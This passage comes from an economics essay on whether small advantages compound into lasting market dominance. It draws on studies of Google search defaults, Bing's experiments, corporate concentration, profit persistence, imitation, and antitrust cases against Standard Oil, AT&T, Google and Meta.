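| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
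| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone pays attention, knows both engines and can switch freely | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

By this estimate, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if everyone were well informed. The rest of its share depends heavily on people never trying another search engine. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones, which was central to the American antitrust case against it. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends more on reinvested profit and habit than on data.

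The model also gives a rough measure of the data loop's strength. Suppose each user gained brings in another *k* users through better results, and each of those brings in *k* more. The total gain per original user is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

When a firm gains market share, the extra user data can improve its product and bring a further gain *k* times as large, which brings another in the same way. If *k* is 0.5, this loop doubles the original gain. If *k* reaches 1, the gains add up without limit and the market tips to one firm. Allcott and colleagues found that the data loop made changes in market share only about 1% larger, which puts *k* at about 0.01.

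I wouldn't rely too much on that exact number, because Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, and it covers only one kind of data on desktop computers, where Bing was already an established rival. For an entrant like Cliqz, *k* could be much higher, but it would have to be 100 times higher before data alone could cause a takeover.

### Thousands of small improvements at Bing

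Platforms also improve through controlled experiments, in which they show randomly chosen users different versions of a page and keep the version that does better. This is probably the purest case of small edges accumulating inside a firm. Ron Kohavi, who then led Microsoft's experimentation team, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School described Bing's experience in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017).

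In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Most gains were much smaller, but Kohavi and Thomke write that dozens of changes a month together raised Bing's revenue per search by 10–25% a year. At that rate, revenue per search would grow to between two and six times its original level in eight years.

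Firms with more customers can detect smaller improvements, even if their ideas are no better. This gives them an advantage because large improvements are rare. Suppose 5% of a site's visitors buy something. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that raises this to 5.05%, the site needs to show each version to about 3 million people. A site with 6 million visitors a month can run the test in a month, while one with 60,000 would need more than eight years.

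Experiments, like investment records, include lucky winners. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of experiments had positive results, and some of those were due to luck, so adding up the measured gains overstates the progress.

Kohavi and Thomke say experiments were a major reason Bing's share of American desktop searches rose from 8% in 2009 to 23%, though Kohavi was describing his own team's work. Even after that rise, Bing remained far behind Google. Allcott and colleagues' more recent figures put Bing's share at 11%, but they probably come from a different way of counting, so the share may not have fallen.

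Bing's experiments made it a much better business, but it didn't overtake Google, most likely because Google was running thousands of experiments too. Suppose one company makes 100 improvements of 0.1% in a year, and its rival makes 80. The first improves by 10.5% and the second by 8.3%, so the first gains only about 2% on its rival. Competitors can also see a better page layout and copy it, and a change that adds 1% to revenue is worth far more dollars to the larger company. If users barely react when search results come in reverse order, they won't switch search engines because of improvements a hundred times smaller.

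### Where the loops hold and where they break

The loops are hardest to escape when a product has learned a lot about one user. Someone who replaces a well-trained thermostat has to train the new one from scratch, even if it is better. But this within-user learning helps a firm keep existing customers more than it helps attract new ones, who have no history with either firm. Hagiu and Wright found that, other things being equal, the winning firm earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. Customers know they will be tied to whichever firm they choose, so the firm has to offer them better terms.

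Other switching costs work in much the same way, whether they come from a contract, purchased apps or forgetfulness. The company with the most data also keeps its advantage when its product must handle many unusual cases, because more data keeps improving the product. If a rival needs to learn only a few common cases, as Cliqz did with popular queries, its product soon becomes as good as the leader's.

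Using several services at once weakens most of these loops. If you install both messaging apps, you can reach all 100 friends and no longer care which is bigger. A driver who works for two ride-hailing companies likewise makes both networks more useful. Portable data helps a newcomer skip part of the learning, although Hagiu and Wright warn that forcing a leader to share its data can backfire, because an entrant that expects to get the data anyway has less reason to offer customers low prices in the meantime. *Data-enabled learning*, their article for the consultancy Oxera, concludes that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

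New technology can make a leader's accumulated advantage less relevant. AI assistants learn mostly from text, so their makers could answer people's questions without first collecting decades of searches and clicks. By November 2026, OpenAI was saying that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (Ehsan, 2026). That would give ChatGPT about 17% of the two companies' combined total, four years after its launch. But OpenAI stands to gain from the comparison, and Ehsan notes that it lacks a baseline and that independent analysts and the earnings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, give a less clear picture.

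Traffic to news sites is a less direct sign of change. Southern (2026), *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that search engines' share of these publishers' page views had fallen to 12% by the third quarter of 2026. As Southern notes, a smaller share doesn't prove that search engines sent fewer readers. It also doesn't show whether any competitor took business from Google. Google could keep about 90% of web search while people take more of their questions elsewhere.

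Adding the new technology to an old rival had much less effect. Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023. When Allcott and colleagues began their experiment a year later, nearly all their participants were still using Google, and hardly any chose Bing until they were paid to try it.

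## How long do leading firms stay ahead, and how fast do rivals catch up?

Google has led web search for more than two decades, but one market isn't enough to show how long leads usually last. Records of thousands of American firms show that concentration has risen for a century, but other firms have continued to replace the leaders.

### A century of rising concentration

The longest series comes from American tax records. Since 1918, the tax authority has published the number of corporations in each size band and how much they own or earn in total. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses these data to estimate that the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018, while the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

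The top 0.1% of US corporations comprised nearly 6,000 companies in 2010, out of about 5.8 million, compared with fewer than 500 in 1930. Concentration still rose when measured using a fixed number of firms. The 100 largest manufacturers held about 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s.

The timing differs between sectors. The table gives the average share of assets that the largest 1% of corporations in each sector held.

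| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |

The researchers attribute rising concentration to economies of scale, according to a Chicago Booth article on their work. Mass production spread through factories and mines first, and information technology later transformed shops and services. In each industry, concentration rose at about the time when research and computing made up a larger share of investment. Such spending favours firms with large sales. Ma reports in ProMarket that the industries that concentrated most over about twenty years also increased their output most. Firms that had simply gained the power to raise prices would normally sell less, so the growth in output fits economies of scale better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because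 large firms may do more research as a result of being large.

Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, in *Business Concentration around the World*, found the same trend in ten countries besides the United States. Where sales data exist, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and 80% in the 2010s. The trends are similar under different competition laws, so it is hard to blame any one government's policy. Employment, by contrast, has hardly become more concentrated. The largest 1% of employers had about half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, perhaps because large firms grew by buying machines.

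Size is also a poor measure of market power. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann give the example of a rental company near the University of Chicago that is not especially large but has a near-monopoly in its neighbourhood. It probably has more market power than most Walmart stores.

Although concentration has risen, Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, and the largest 1% of corporations have not pulled noticeably further ahead of the rest on this measure. If large firms had grown because their decision-making advantage kept growing, you might expect their profit margins to rise relative to other firms'. But this is only weak evidence against a growing advantage, because a firm could pass its savings on to customers instead of earning higher margins.

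### The generation of 1900

Rising concentration would be more worrying if the same firms had stayed at the top all along. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) checks this by comparing the 388 largest American industrial firms (manufacturers and mining companies) in 1955 and 2018. It uses *Fortune* magazine's lists, which rank companies by sales. Only 21% of the 1955 group were still among the 388 largest in 2018. Another 21% survived inside a listed company that had bought them, as Quaker Oats did inside PepsiCo, but this figure overstates their staying power because some were sold after doing badly.

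If firms dropped out at a steady rate, a survival rate of 21% over 63 years would mean that half of the remaining firms dropped out about every 28 years. A permanent growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year would take 230 years to raise a firm's share from 1% to 50%, about eight times as long.

Yet the firms at the top have been getting older. The median age of a top industrial firm was 30 in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. In all three years, the most common starting period was 1880 to 1920. Firms from those four decades made up 55% of the top industrial firms in 1955 and 35% in 2018, still far more than any other generation. Most of these old firms had not been at the top the whole time. Of the 137 that were on the 2018 list, only 50 were among the top 388 in 1955. Those that rose later include Harley-Davidson, Clorox and Xerox.

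Retail has no such generation. The largest American retailers and wholesalers of the 1950s were mostly founded around 1900, but those of 2018 were mostly founded between the 1960s and the 1980s. Nine of the top 50 in the mid-1950s (18%) were still in the top 50 in 2018. That is close to the figure for industry, although the comparison is rough because a top 50 is harder to stay in than a top 388. Leading retailers may therefore have been about as likely to stay on top as leading manufacturers, but those that dropped out were usually replaced by younger companies, while the manufacturers that dropped out were often replaced by companies just as old.

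To explain this, Ma and colleagues built a model in which a firm's productivity has three parts:

log(productivity) = log(starting quality) + 0.003 × age + accumulated luck.

The middle term is learning from experience, at 0.3% a year. New firms can also pay to adopt a large-scale technology, whose cost falls steeply between 1860 and 1900. Existing firms can't switch to it because they have built their organisations around the old methods. Only about one new firm in a thousand is good enough for the technology to be worth its cost.

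In the model, the new technology magnifies the effect of small productivity differences on firm size. A firm that is 1% more productive than a rival ends up about 2.8% larger with the old technology and 4.7% larger with the new one. It then stops gaining on the rival because expanding further would cost more than it earned, so a permanent productivity advantage in this model makes a firm permanently larger but doesn't compound.

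Learning gives early firms a head start that later firms can't easily make up. A firm that began 50 years before an equally good rival is about 16% more productive because of its experience. With the new technology, that advantage makes it twice as large. When Ma and colleagues removed learning from the model, the generation of 1900 was no longer the largest by 2018. With learning included, that generation was still visible 250 years after the technology appeared.

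For any single firm, though, luck matters far more than a head start. In the model, a typical run of good luck raises a firm's productivity by about as much as 145 years of learning, and a run of bad luck lowers it by as much, so a good firm from 1900 can easily drop off the list. Half of the effect of luck wears off in about eight years. Across a whole generation of firms, good and bad luck largely cancel out but the head start remains, so the generation stays ahead even though the ranking of its firms keeps changing.

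Two other explanations, rapid market growth and rising barriers to entry, fit less well. If rapid market growth had created the special generation, that generation should date from the 1960s, at the end of the long boom in American manufacturing. Rising barriers to entry would have protected firms dating from 1850 as much as those from 1900, so the model can remove the older firms only with so much random change that almost no leader from 1955 survives to 2018.

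Ma and colleagues chose the model's parameters partly to match the ages of the top firms, so matching those ages doesn't test the model. Better evidence is that the model also roughly reproduces the overlap between the 1955 and 2018 lists, which they did not build in. In retail, the parameters that fit best involve almost no learning. This may be because rivals can copy a shop more easily than a factory, or because chains struggle to spread an improvement to thousands of branches.

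Germany also has a special generation of manufacturers, but Britain doesn't. The historian Alfred Chandler thought British owners were slower to invest in large plants and professional managers. This is consistent with the model, in which slow adoption of the new technology prevents a special generation from forming. The largest American service companies were still fairly young in 2018, with a median age of 43. They may be the next special generation, but it will take several decades to tell.

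### Are American leaders harder to displace now?

An average over 63 years can hide a recent change. In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) estimated that the rate at which the four largest firms in an American industry lose their places rose for several decades after 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying that a leader's chance of dropping out of the top four within four years had fallen from over 20% to around 10%. Half the leaders would lose their places in about 12 years at a steady 20%, and in about 26 years at 10%.

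Between 1970 and 2000, concentration increased while leaders became easier to displace, so rising concentration doesn't necessarily make leaders harder to displace.

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, attribute most of the drop since 2000 to software that leading firms develop for themselves, such as the systems Walmart and Amazon use to manage stock and deliveries. Spending on such software rose much faster at leading firms than at the firms just below them. The gaps between the two groups in research, acquisitions and lobbying did not change at the same time. Bessen and colleagues think the relationship is causal, but a firm that expects to keep its position also has more reason to invest in software, which could account for some of the relationship.

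Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon offer two possible explanations for rising concentration and profits, which can both be true. Leading firms may have become more efficient, or they may have become entrenched, so that they can charge high prices without fear of losing customers. In *Fading Stars* (2019), they looked for signs of greater efficiency in the 20 most valuable American firms and in the four most valuable in each of 62 industries. The industry leaders added about 0.72 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1960 to 2000, but only 0.43 points from 2001 to 2016. Gutiérrez and Philippon suspect that lobbying and regulation have raised barriers to entry, but allow that new ideas may be getting harder to find.

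*Fading Stars* also found that these firms' sales, excluding sales abroad, had not grown relative to the economy. This seems to contradict the tax records, but the two studies cover very different groups of firms. Kwon and colleagues' top 0.1% includes thousands of companies, and they note that studies of a few giants tend to find weaker trends. The data in *Fading Stars* also end in 2016, so they miss the recent growth of the largest technology companies.

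Albrecht and Decker (2025), in *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, found no convincing link between changes in industries' markups since the 1980s and changes in their dynamism, the rate at which new firms appear and jobs move between firms. Markups measure how far prices exceed costs, and the paper used them to gauge firms' power over prices. If entrenchment were the main problem, industries where that power grew more should also have become less dynamic, but in some comparisons their dynamism held up better. Bessen and colleagues similarly found that leaders in high-markup industries were more likely to lose their places, perhaps because high profits attract challengers.

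These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Neither Albrecht and Decker nor Gutiérrez and Philippon examined whether the top four firms changed, so the evidence that American leaders have become harder to displace comes mostly from Bessen. That evidence is reasonably strong that displacement has declined, but weaker on why.

In Europe the change looks smaller. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has studied 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Its paper *Industry concentration in Europe* (2024) reports that average concentration rose from 26% to more than 31%. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (2025) measures whether leading firms kept their lead and their ranks, and how much their market shares moved. It finds that leaders were about as open to challenge at the end of the period as at the start, though there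 were some signs that they had become less so. *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* (2025) uses more narrowly defined markets and covers 2012 to 2021. It finds a clearer pattern, in which concentration rose and turnover among leaders fell.

### How fast high profits fade

A leader's profits can shrink long before it loses its place. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French measured how quickly this happens in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000), using American firms' accounts from the 1960s to the 1990s. In their simplest model, 38% of the gap between a firm's profitability and its expected level disappears each year. If a fraction *r* of the gap disappears each year, its half-life in years is

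ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*).

If a firm's extra profitability shrinks by 38% a year, half of it is gone in about 17 months. A firm that earns 10 percentage points more than expected on its assets would earn about 6 points more the next year and less than 1 point more after five years. Even if it reinvested all of the extra profit and its rivals grew at the normal rate, a 1% market share would rise to only about 1.2%.

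Fama and French also found that profits return to normal faster when they are unusually low than when they are unusually high. Firms can close or repair a failing business quickly, and a large loss is often a one-off.

But some of this fading is purely statistical rather than the work of rivals, and people can easily confuse the two. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), the statistician Horace Secrist sorted department stores and other firms by their profits in 1920. Over the following decade, the best and worst groups both moved towards the average, and Secrist concluded that competition was making businesses mediocre. The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out that the sorting had produced the result. The stores with the highest profits in 1920 included many that had had a lucky year. If Secrist had sorted the stores by their profits in the final year, the groups would have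 appeared to move away from the average over the decade. His result therefore didn't show that profits across all the stores had become more alike.

To separate the two effects, suppose a fraction *λ* of the differences in measured profits reflects real advantages, and the rest is luck or accounting noise that lasts one year. Suppose also that a fraction *ρ* of each real advantage survives each year. If you pick firms for their high profits this year, you should expect a fraction *λρ*ᵏ of their extra profit to remain after *k* years. In every row of the table, 62% remains after one year, as in Fama and French's estimate.

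| Share of profit differences that is real | Extra profit left after 1 year | Extra profit left after 5 years | Half-life of the real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 9% | 1.4 years |
| 75% | 62% | 29% | 3.6 years |
| 62% | 62% | 62% | never fades |

Telling which row applies takes more than one year of data. The measured advantage falls in the first year both in the top row, where rivals eliminate it almost at once, and in the bottom row, where rivals do nothing and the fall is only measurement error that doesn't persist. The two rows differ in what happens in later years.

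Unusually high or low profits seem to return to normal partly because of competition. In *Market Competition, Earnings Management, and Persistence in Accounting Profitability around the World* (2014), Paul Healy, George Serafeim and colleagues compared about 48,000 firms in 49 countries and found that profitability returned to normal faster in countries with more competition between firms. Measurement noise alone wouldn't produce that pattern unless accounts were also noisier in those countries.

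Some advantages, however, last far longer than 17 months. Fama and French measured how fast a firm's profitability returns to the level you would expect from its own dividends and market value, and that level can stay well above average for years. Dennis Mueller followed about 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972 for *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) and found that their profit rates converged only partly. *The Economist* reported in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2016) that a very profitable American firm had an 80% chance of still being very profitable ten years later, up from about 50% in the 1990s. At the rate in the top row of the table, less than 1% of the extra profit would be left after ten years.

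Some of that increase may come from accounting. Companies usually record research and advertising as yearly expenses and don't count the resulting know-how and brands as assets. This can make their return on assets look high indefinitely, and firms that rely on know-how and brands make up more of the economy than they used to. Even so, 17 months is better read as the time a firm takes to get back to its own normal returns than as the time a real advantage lasts.

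### How rivals learn what a leader knows

Rivals usually learn soon what a successful firm is doing. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Competitors typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned details of how the innovation worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through patents, staff who changed jobs, suppliers and customers that the firms shared, and engineers who took the product apart.

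A firm may know how a product works and still not be able to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products and found that copying one cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. By these figures, if a product took three years to develop and a rival starts copying it a year after launch, the rival will need a little over two more years. The inventor will then have had the market to itself for about three years.

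Patents often don't delay imitation for long. In the same study, rivals had copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed nearly 1,500 American industrial laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) and found that managers in most industries relied more on secrecy and on being first than on patents. Drugs were an exception, because without a patent, a rival that knows a drug's formula can make it cheaply.

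Secrecy works best for methods that a firm uses only internally. A rival can study a new car by taking it apart, but that won't reveal how the carmaker decides how many to build. An advantage in decision-making should therefore be harder to copy than an advantage in a product, at least until people who know the method take it to another employer, as Jane Street alleged its traders had done.

A firm's factories, sales staff and repair networks can matter more than its ideas. David Teece called such resources *complementary assets* in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the CT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and fast repairs, which competitors such as General Electric were much better placed to provide. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight.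 Complementary assets slow down firms trying to copy a large company, but they also help the large company copy smaller ones. An established company may therefore earn most of the money from a newcomer's slightly better ideas.

Rivals seem to have become much faster at entering new markets over the twentieth century. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort examined 46 major products in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001). The average time before competitors started entering the market fell from almost 33 years for products from around 1900 to 3.4 years for those from 1967 to 1986.

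### Has copying slowed down?

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that the trend has since reversed. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), they model an economy in which two firms compete in each industry, and one may be several technological steps ahead of the other. The leader moves further ahead by innovating, and the follower can catch up through its own research or when the leader's knowledge spreads to it.

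A simplified version shows why it matters how fast knowledge spreads. Suppose the follower does no research, the leader gains an average of one step every five years, and the follower learns everything the leader knows once every ten years on average. The leader will then be two steps ahead on average. If the follower catches up only once every twenty years, the average lead doubles to four steps. The lead would grow without limit only if the follower stopped catching up altogether.

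In the full model, firms also vary how hard they innovate. They try hardest when level, because a single step then wins the market. A follower that is far behind tends to give up, and its leader can then relax. Slower copying therefore leads to larger gaps, higher markups, fewer new firms and slower growth, much as in American data since about 1980. Akcigit and Ates compared this explanation with lower company taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry, and concluded that slower copying accounted for most of the change. As supporting evidence, they report that patents have become more concentrated among the firms that hold the most.

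The argument has serious weaknesses. Akcigit and Ates infer the slowdown from its supposed effects, which another cause could also have produced. Concentration was already rising in the 1930s, so a change since 1980 can't explain most of the trend, though it could explain why fewer new firms have appeared recently.

If slower copying both raised markups and reduced dynamism, the two changes should have occurred in the same industries, but Albrecht and Decker point out that they mostly occurred in different ones. Akcigit and Ates could reply that the effects spread through the whole economy, but they would need to explain how.

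Supporters of the argument often cite a widening productivity gap between the best firms and the rest, but slow copying of the top firms in that data is weak evidence about whether anyone can catch Google. Gutiérrez and Philippon note that the average top manufacturer in the international data behind this claim has only 74 employees and about $50 million in revenue.

More direct evidence on the largest firms comes from patents and points the other way. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies patents that combine technologies in new ways. It finds that knowledge from very large firms' patents of this kind has spread more since 2001, relative to knowledge from other firms' patents, than it did before. But patents contain only what firms choose to publish. A rival can read Amazon's patents but not its stock-control software,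 so copying could have become easier for patented inventions and harder for the in-house systems that Bessen and colleagues think now protect leading firms.

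## Can law and politics undo dominance, or does dominance capture them?

When rivals can't catch up with a leader, a court or legislature may still be able to break it up, regulate it or tax it. The United States broke up two of the most dominant firms in its history, Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984. Both lost their dominance, but only after holding it for decades.

### Two break-ups

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 10% of American oil in 1870 and about 90% by 1880. To gain share that fast, it had to outgrow its rivals by about 44 percentage points a year, far more than slightly better decisions could produce. Standard bought most of its competitors, and it shipped so much oil that railways gave it secret discounts.

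In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust that held the business together. The owners reorganised under New Jersey law and carried on. The federal government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911, about thirty years after Standard had reached 90% of refining. By then, its share had fallen to about 64%, partly because Gulf and Texaco had grown up around new oil fields in Texas. Before the break-up, rivals had been growing about 5 percentage points a year faster than Standard.

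The court's order split Standard Oil into 34 companies and ended Rockefeller's control of the oil market. But each shareholder received a stake in every one of the companies, and when their share prices soared, Rockefeller became richer than ever.

AT&T ran about 80% of America's local telephones and nearly all its long-distance calls. Regulators had long accepted its monopoly in exchange for control over its prices. The government sued in 1974, and under a settlement AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies at the start of 1984. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90% to about half by 1995, which means its rivals' revenue grew about 20 percentage points a year faster than its own.

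This correction was much faster than Standard's decline because it removed the source of the advantage. Long-distance calls had to pass through local networks, and the new owners of those networks had to treat AT&T's competitors the same as AT&T. Much of the old system later recombined. One of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, but by then it faced competition from cable and mobile firms.

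### Google and Meta

| Firm | Government sued | Outcome | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Broken up in 1911 | – |
| AT&T | 1974 | Broken up in 1984 | – |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Lost in August 2024, remedies in September 2025 | Both sides appealing |
| Meta | December 2020 | Won in November 2025 | Government appealing |

The search case concerns Google's payments to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Department of Justice (2025) describes a "self-reinforcing cycle of monopolization", in which Google spent its monopoly profits on the deals that shut out competitors.

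Mehta's remedies were much milder than the government wanted. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. For six years, Google must share parts of its search data with qualified competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. It can't sign exclusive deals, but it can still pay to be the default. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) objects that the second ruling left in place the payments the first had condemned.

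The states that joined the suit say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. They have a good point if Allcott and colleagues are right that defaults matter far more to Google's market share than search data does.

Google wants the whole verdict overturned. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). That principle is widely accepted, but the two sides disagree about whether paying for defaults counts as competition on the merits. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. Both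 sides had asked for it to be held as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google also lost a separate case over its advertising software, and in September 2026 the judge in that case also declined to break it up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026), who works for a group that supported the government in both cases, complains that two judges have found that Google broke the law but have not taken away its "competitive weapons". Google is not the only firm to have avoided a breakup. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology firms, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

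The third failure was the case against Meta, which bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had allowed both purchases, sued in 2020 to undo them. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. He found that it had not done so, because TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta for people's time. Meta says friends' posts have shrunk to less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC asked an appeals court in October to revive the case.

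You could read the Meta ruling as evidence that markets correct dominance before the law needs to, or that a firm can keep what it bought if the case takes long enough. Both readings have some merit. TikTok did take much of Meta's audience, but it came from a Chinese company whose home market Facebook couldn't enter because the Chinese government blocks it. A world with a single market and a single government might not have produced such a challenger.

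### Is the law too slow?

A five-year lawsuit is short compared with the time a small edge needs to compound. Suppose a firm has half of a market when the government sues. If it grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, its share rises to 52.5% by the end of the case. If it grows 10 points faster, its share reaches 62%. It reaches 97% only if the ratio of its share to its rivals' combined share doubles every year, and no court order may then be able to restore its rivals.

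Courts have plenty of time to respond to most advantages in trading, bargaining or product design. Their bigger problem is that they usually have no grounds to act, because growing large through better decisions is legal. The government could sue Google only because Google had paid for exclusive defaults.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets duties for "gatekeepers" in advance, to avoid delay and the need to prove abuse. Gatekeepers include platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and very large revenues. Their duties include letting users move their data elsewhere and not ranking their own services above competitors'. The European Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, and their duties began six months later. By contrast, the Commission opened a case about Google's shopping results under the older approach in 2010 and didn't win the final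 appeal until 2024.

Rules written in advance cover only the practices that legislators anticipated, and the penalties may be too small to matter. In April 2025, the first fines under the Act were €200 million for Meta and €500 million for Apple, which was about half a day of Apple's revenue. The maximum fine, 10% of worldwide revenue, would matter to any firm.

### What taxes do to a growth gap

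Taxes don't require anyone to prove wrongdoing, but many do little to stop a leader from pulling away. Suppose a firm earns 12% a year, its rivals earn 10%, and all of them reinvest their profits. A 25% tax on profits lowers those returns to 9% and 7.5%. The growth gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.5, so the firm needs about 306 years instead of 230 to go from a 1% share to 50%.

A flat 2% tax on everyone's wealth would lower the leader's growth rate and everyone else's by 2 points each, so the gap between them would stay the same if the government spent the money on, say, roads. If the government divided the proceeds equally among the population, the same tax could prevent a takeover, as in the yard-sale model with redistribution. A tax on only the largest fortunes would also work, provided it cost them as much each year as their edge earned.

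Inheritance taxes come close to that. The top rate in the United States is now 40%, and paying it once every thirty years slows a fortune's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year. From 1941 to 1976 the top rate was 77%, which would slow growth by about 4.9 points. Few families pay the full rate, because they can use trusts and charitable foundations, and companies don't pay the tax at all, because it is due only when a person dies. Legislators also set the rate, and the owners of large fortunes can try to influence them.

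### A policymaker who wants to be needed

Zingales calls the loop between money and political power the "Medici vicious cycle", after the Florentine banking family. Cosimo de' Medici used the bank's wealth to win allies and became the city's unofficial ruler in 1434. He then used his power to benefit himself, including by taxing rival families heavily. The bank collapsed in 1494, but the Medici returned to power in 1512 and became dukes in 1532, so their political power outlasted the business that had paid for it.

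According to Zingales, how far the cycle goes depends on conditions such as independent courts, a free press and limits on campaign money. He also warns that a government strong enough to crush any company can take bribes from all of them, so he wants a balance in which neither side controls the other.

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) modeled the cycle in *Market Competition and Political Influence* and found that it has a limit. In the model, two firms compete, and one has lower costs. A policymaker can set a minimum standard that only the lower-cost firm can meet, which makes that firm a monopolist. In return, the firm gives the policymaker a fixed share of the extra profit it earns from this protection.

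Suppose each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, starting from $100, and the weaker firm's cost is $50 a unit.

| Leader's cost per unit | Leader's profit with competition | Profit as a protected monopolist | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $544 | $900 | $356 |
| $30 | $900 | $1,225 | $325 |
| $20 | $1,344 | $1,600 | $256 |
| $10 | $1,878 | $2,025 | $147 |
| $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 | nothing |

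In the bottom row, the leader can drive out its competitor without help, so it has no reason to pay the policymaker. The policymaker avoids becoming irrelevant by withdrawing protection once the leader gets too far ahead and letting the competitor catch up.

The leader anticipates this. Suppose the policymaker takes half of the value of protection and will withdraw the protection if the leader's cost falls below $20. At a cost of $20, the leader keeps $1,472. At $19, without protection, it would earn only $1,394, so it stops improving. The market ends up with a protected monopoly and old technology, which the three economists call the "worst of both worlds" in their summary for ProMarket.

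The result is much more worrying if the excluded firm gives up and leaves for good. The policymaker can then no longer threaten the leader with competition, so the leader stops holding back, invests more, and eventually becomes a highly efficient monopolist that needs no protection. Callander and colleagues describe this outcome as "preordained from the moment the firm gained an initial capability advantage", although someone who looked only at the final state would think the firm had won through sheer ability.

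This model comes close to formalizing every step from a small edge to permanent dominance, but it omits most of what could interrupt that process. It has only two firms and one self-interested policymaker who stays in office forever. An election, an honest successor or a third firm from abroad could change the outcome.

### Mergers and lobbying

The model assumes that market power leads firms to seek political favours. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* (2024), using data on American companies from 1999 to 2017. They compared the merging firms' combined political spending before the merger with the merged firm's spending afterwards, so that adding two budgets together would not look like an increase in lobbying.

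They reason that competitors have to share the benefits of a favourable rule. If a tariff raises the price of steel, two steelmakers will compete away part of the gain. A merged firm keeps more of it, so it has more reason to pay for lobbying.

Mergers don't happen at random, so the study used two methods. The first followed firms over time and controlled for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. The second relied on merger waves, periods when many firms in an industry merge at about the same time. Firms with more revenue in those industries became more likely to merge, for reasons that probably had little to do with their own lobbying plans.

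| Effect of an average merger | Following firms over time | Using merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lobbying per half-year | $69,000–$74,000 | $142,000–$179,000 |
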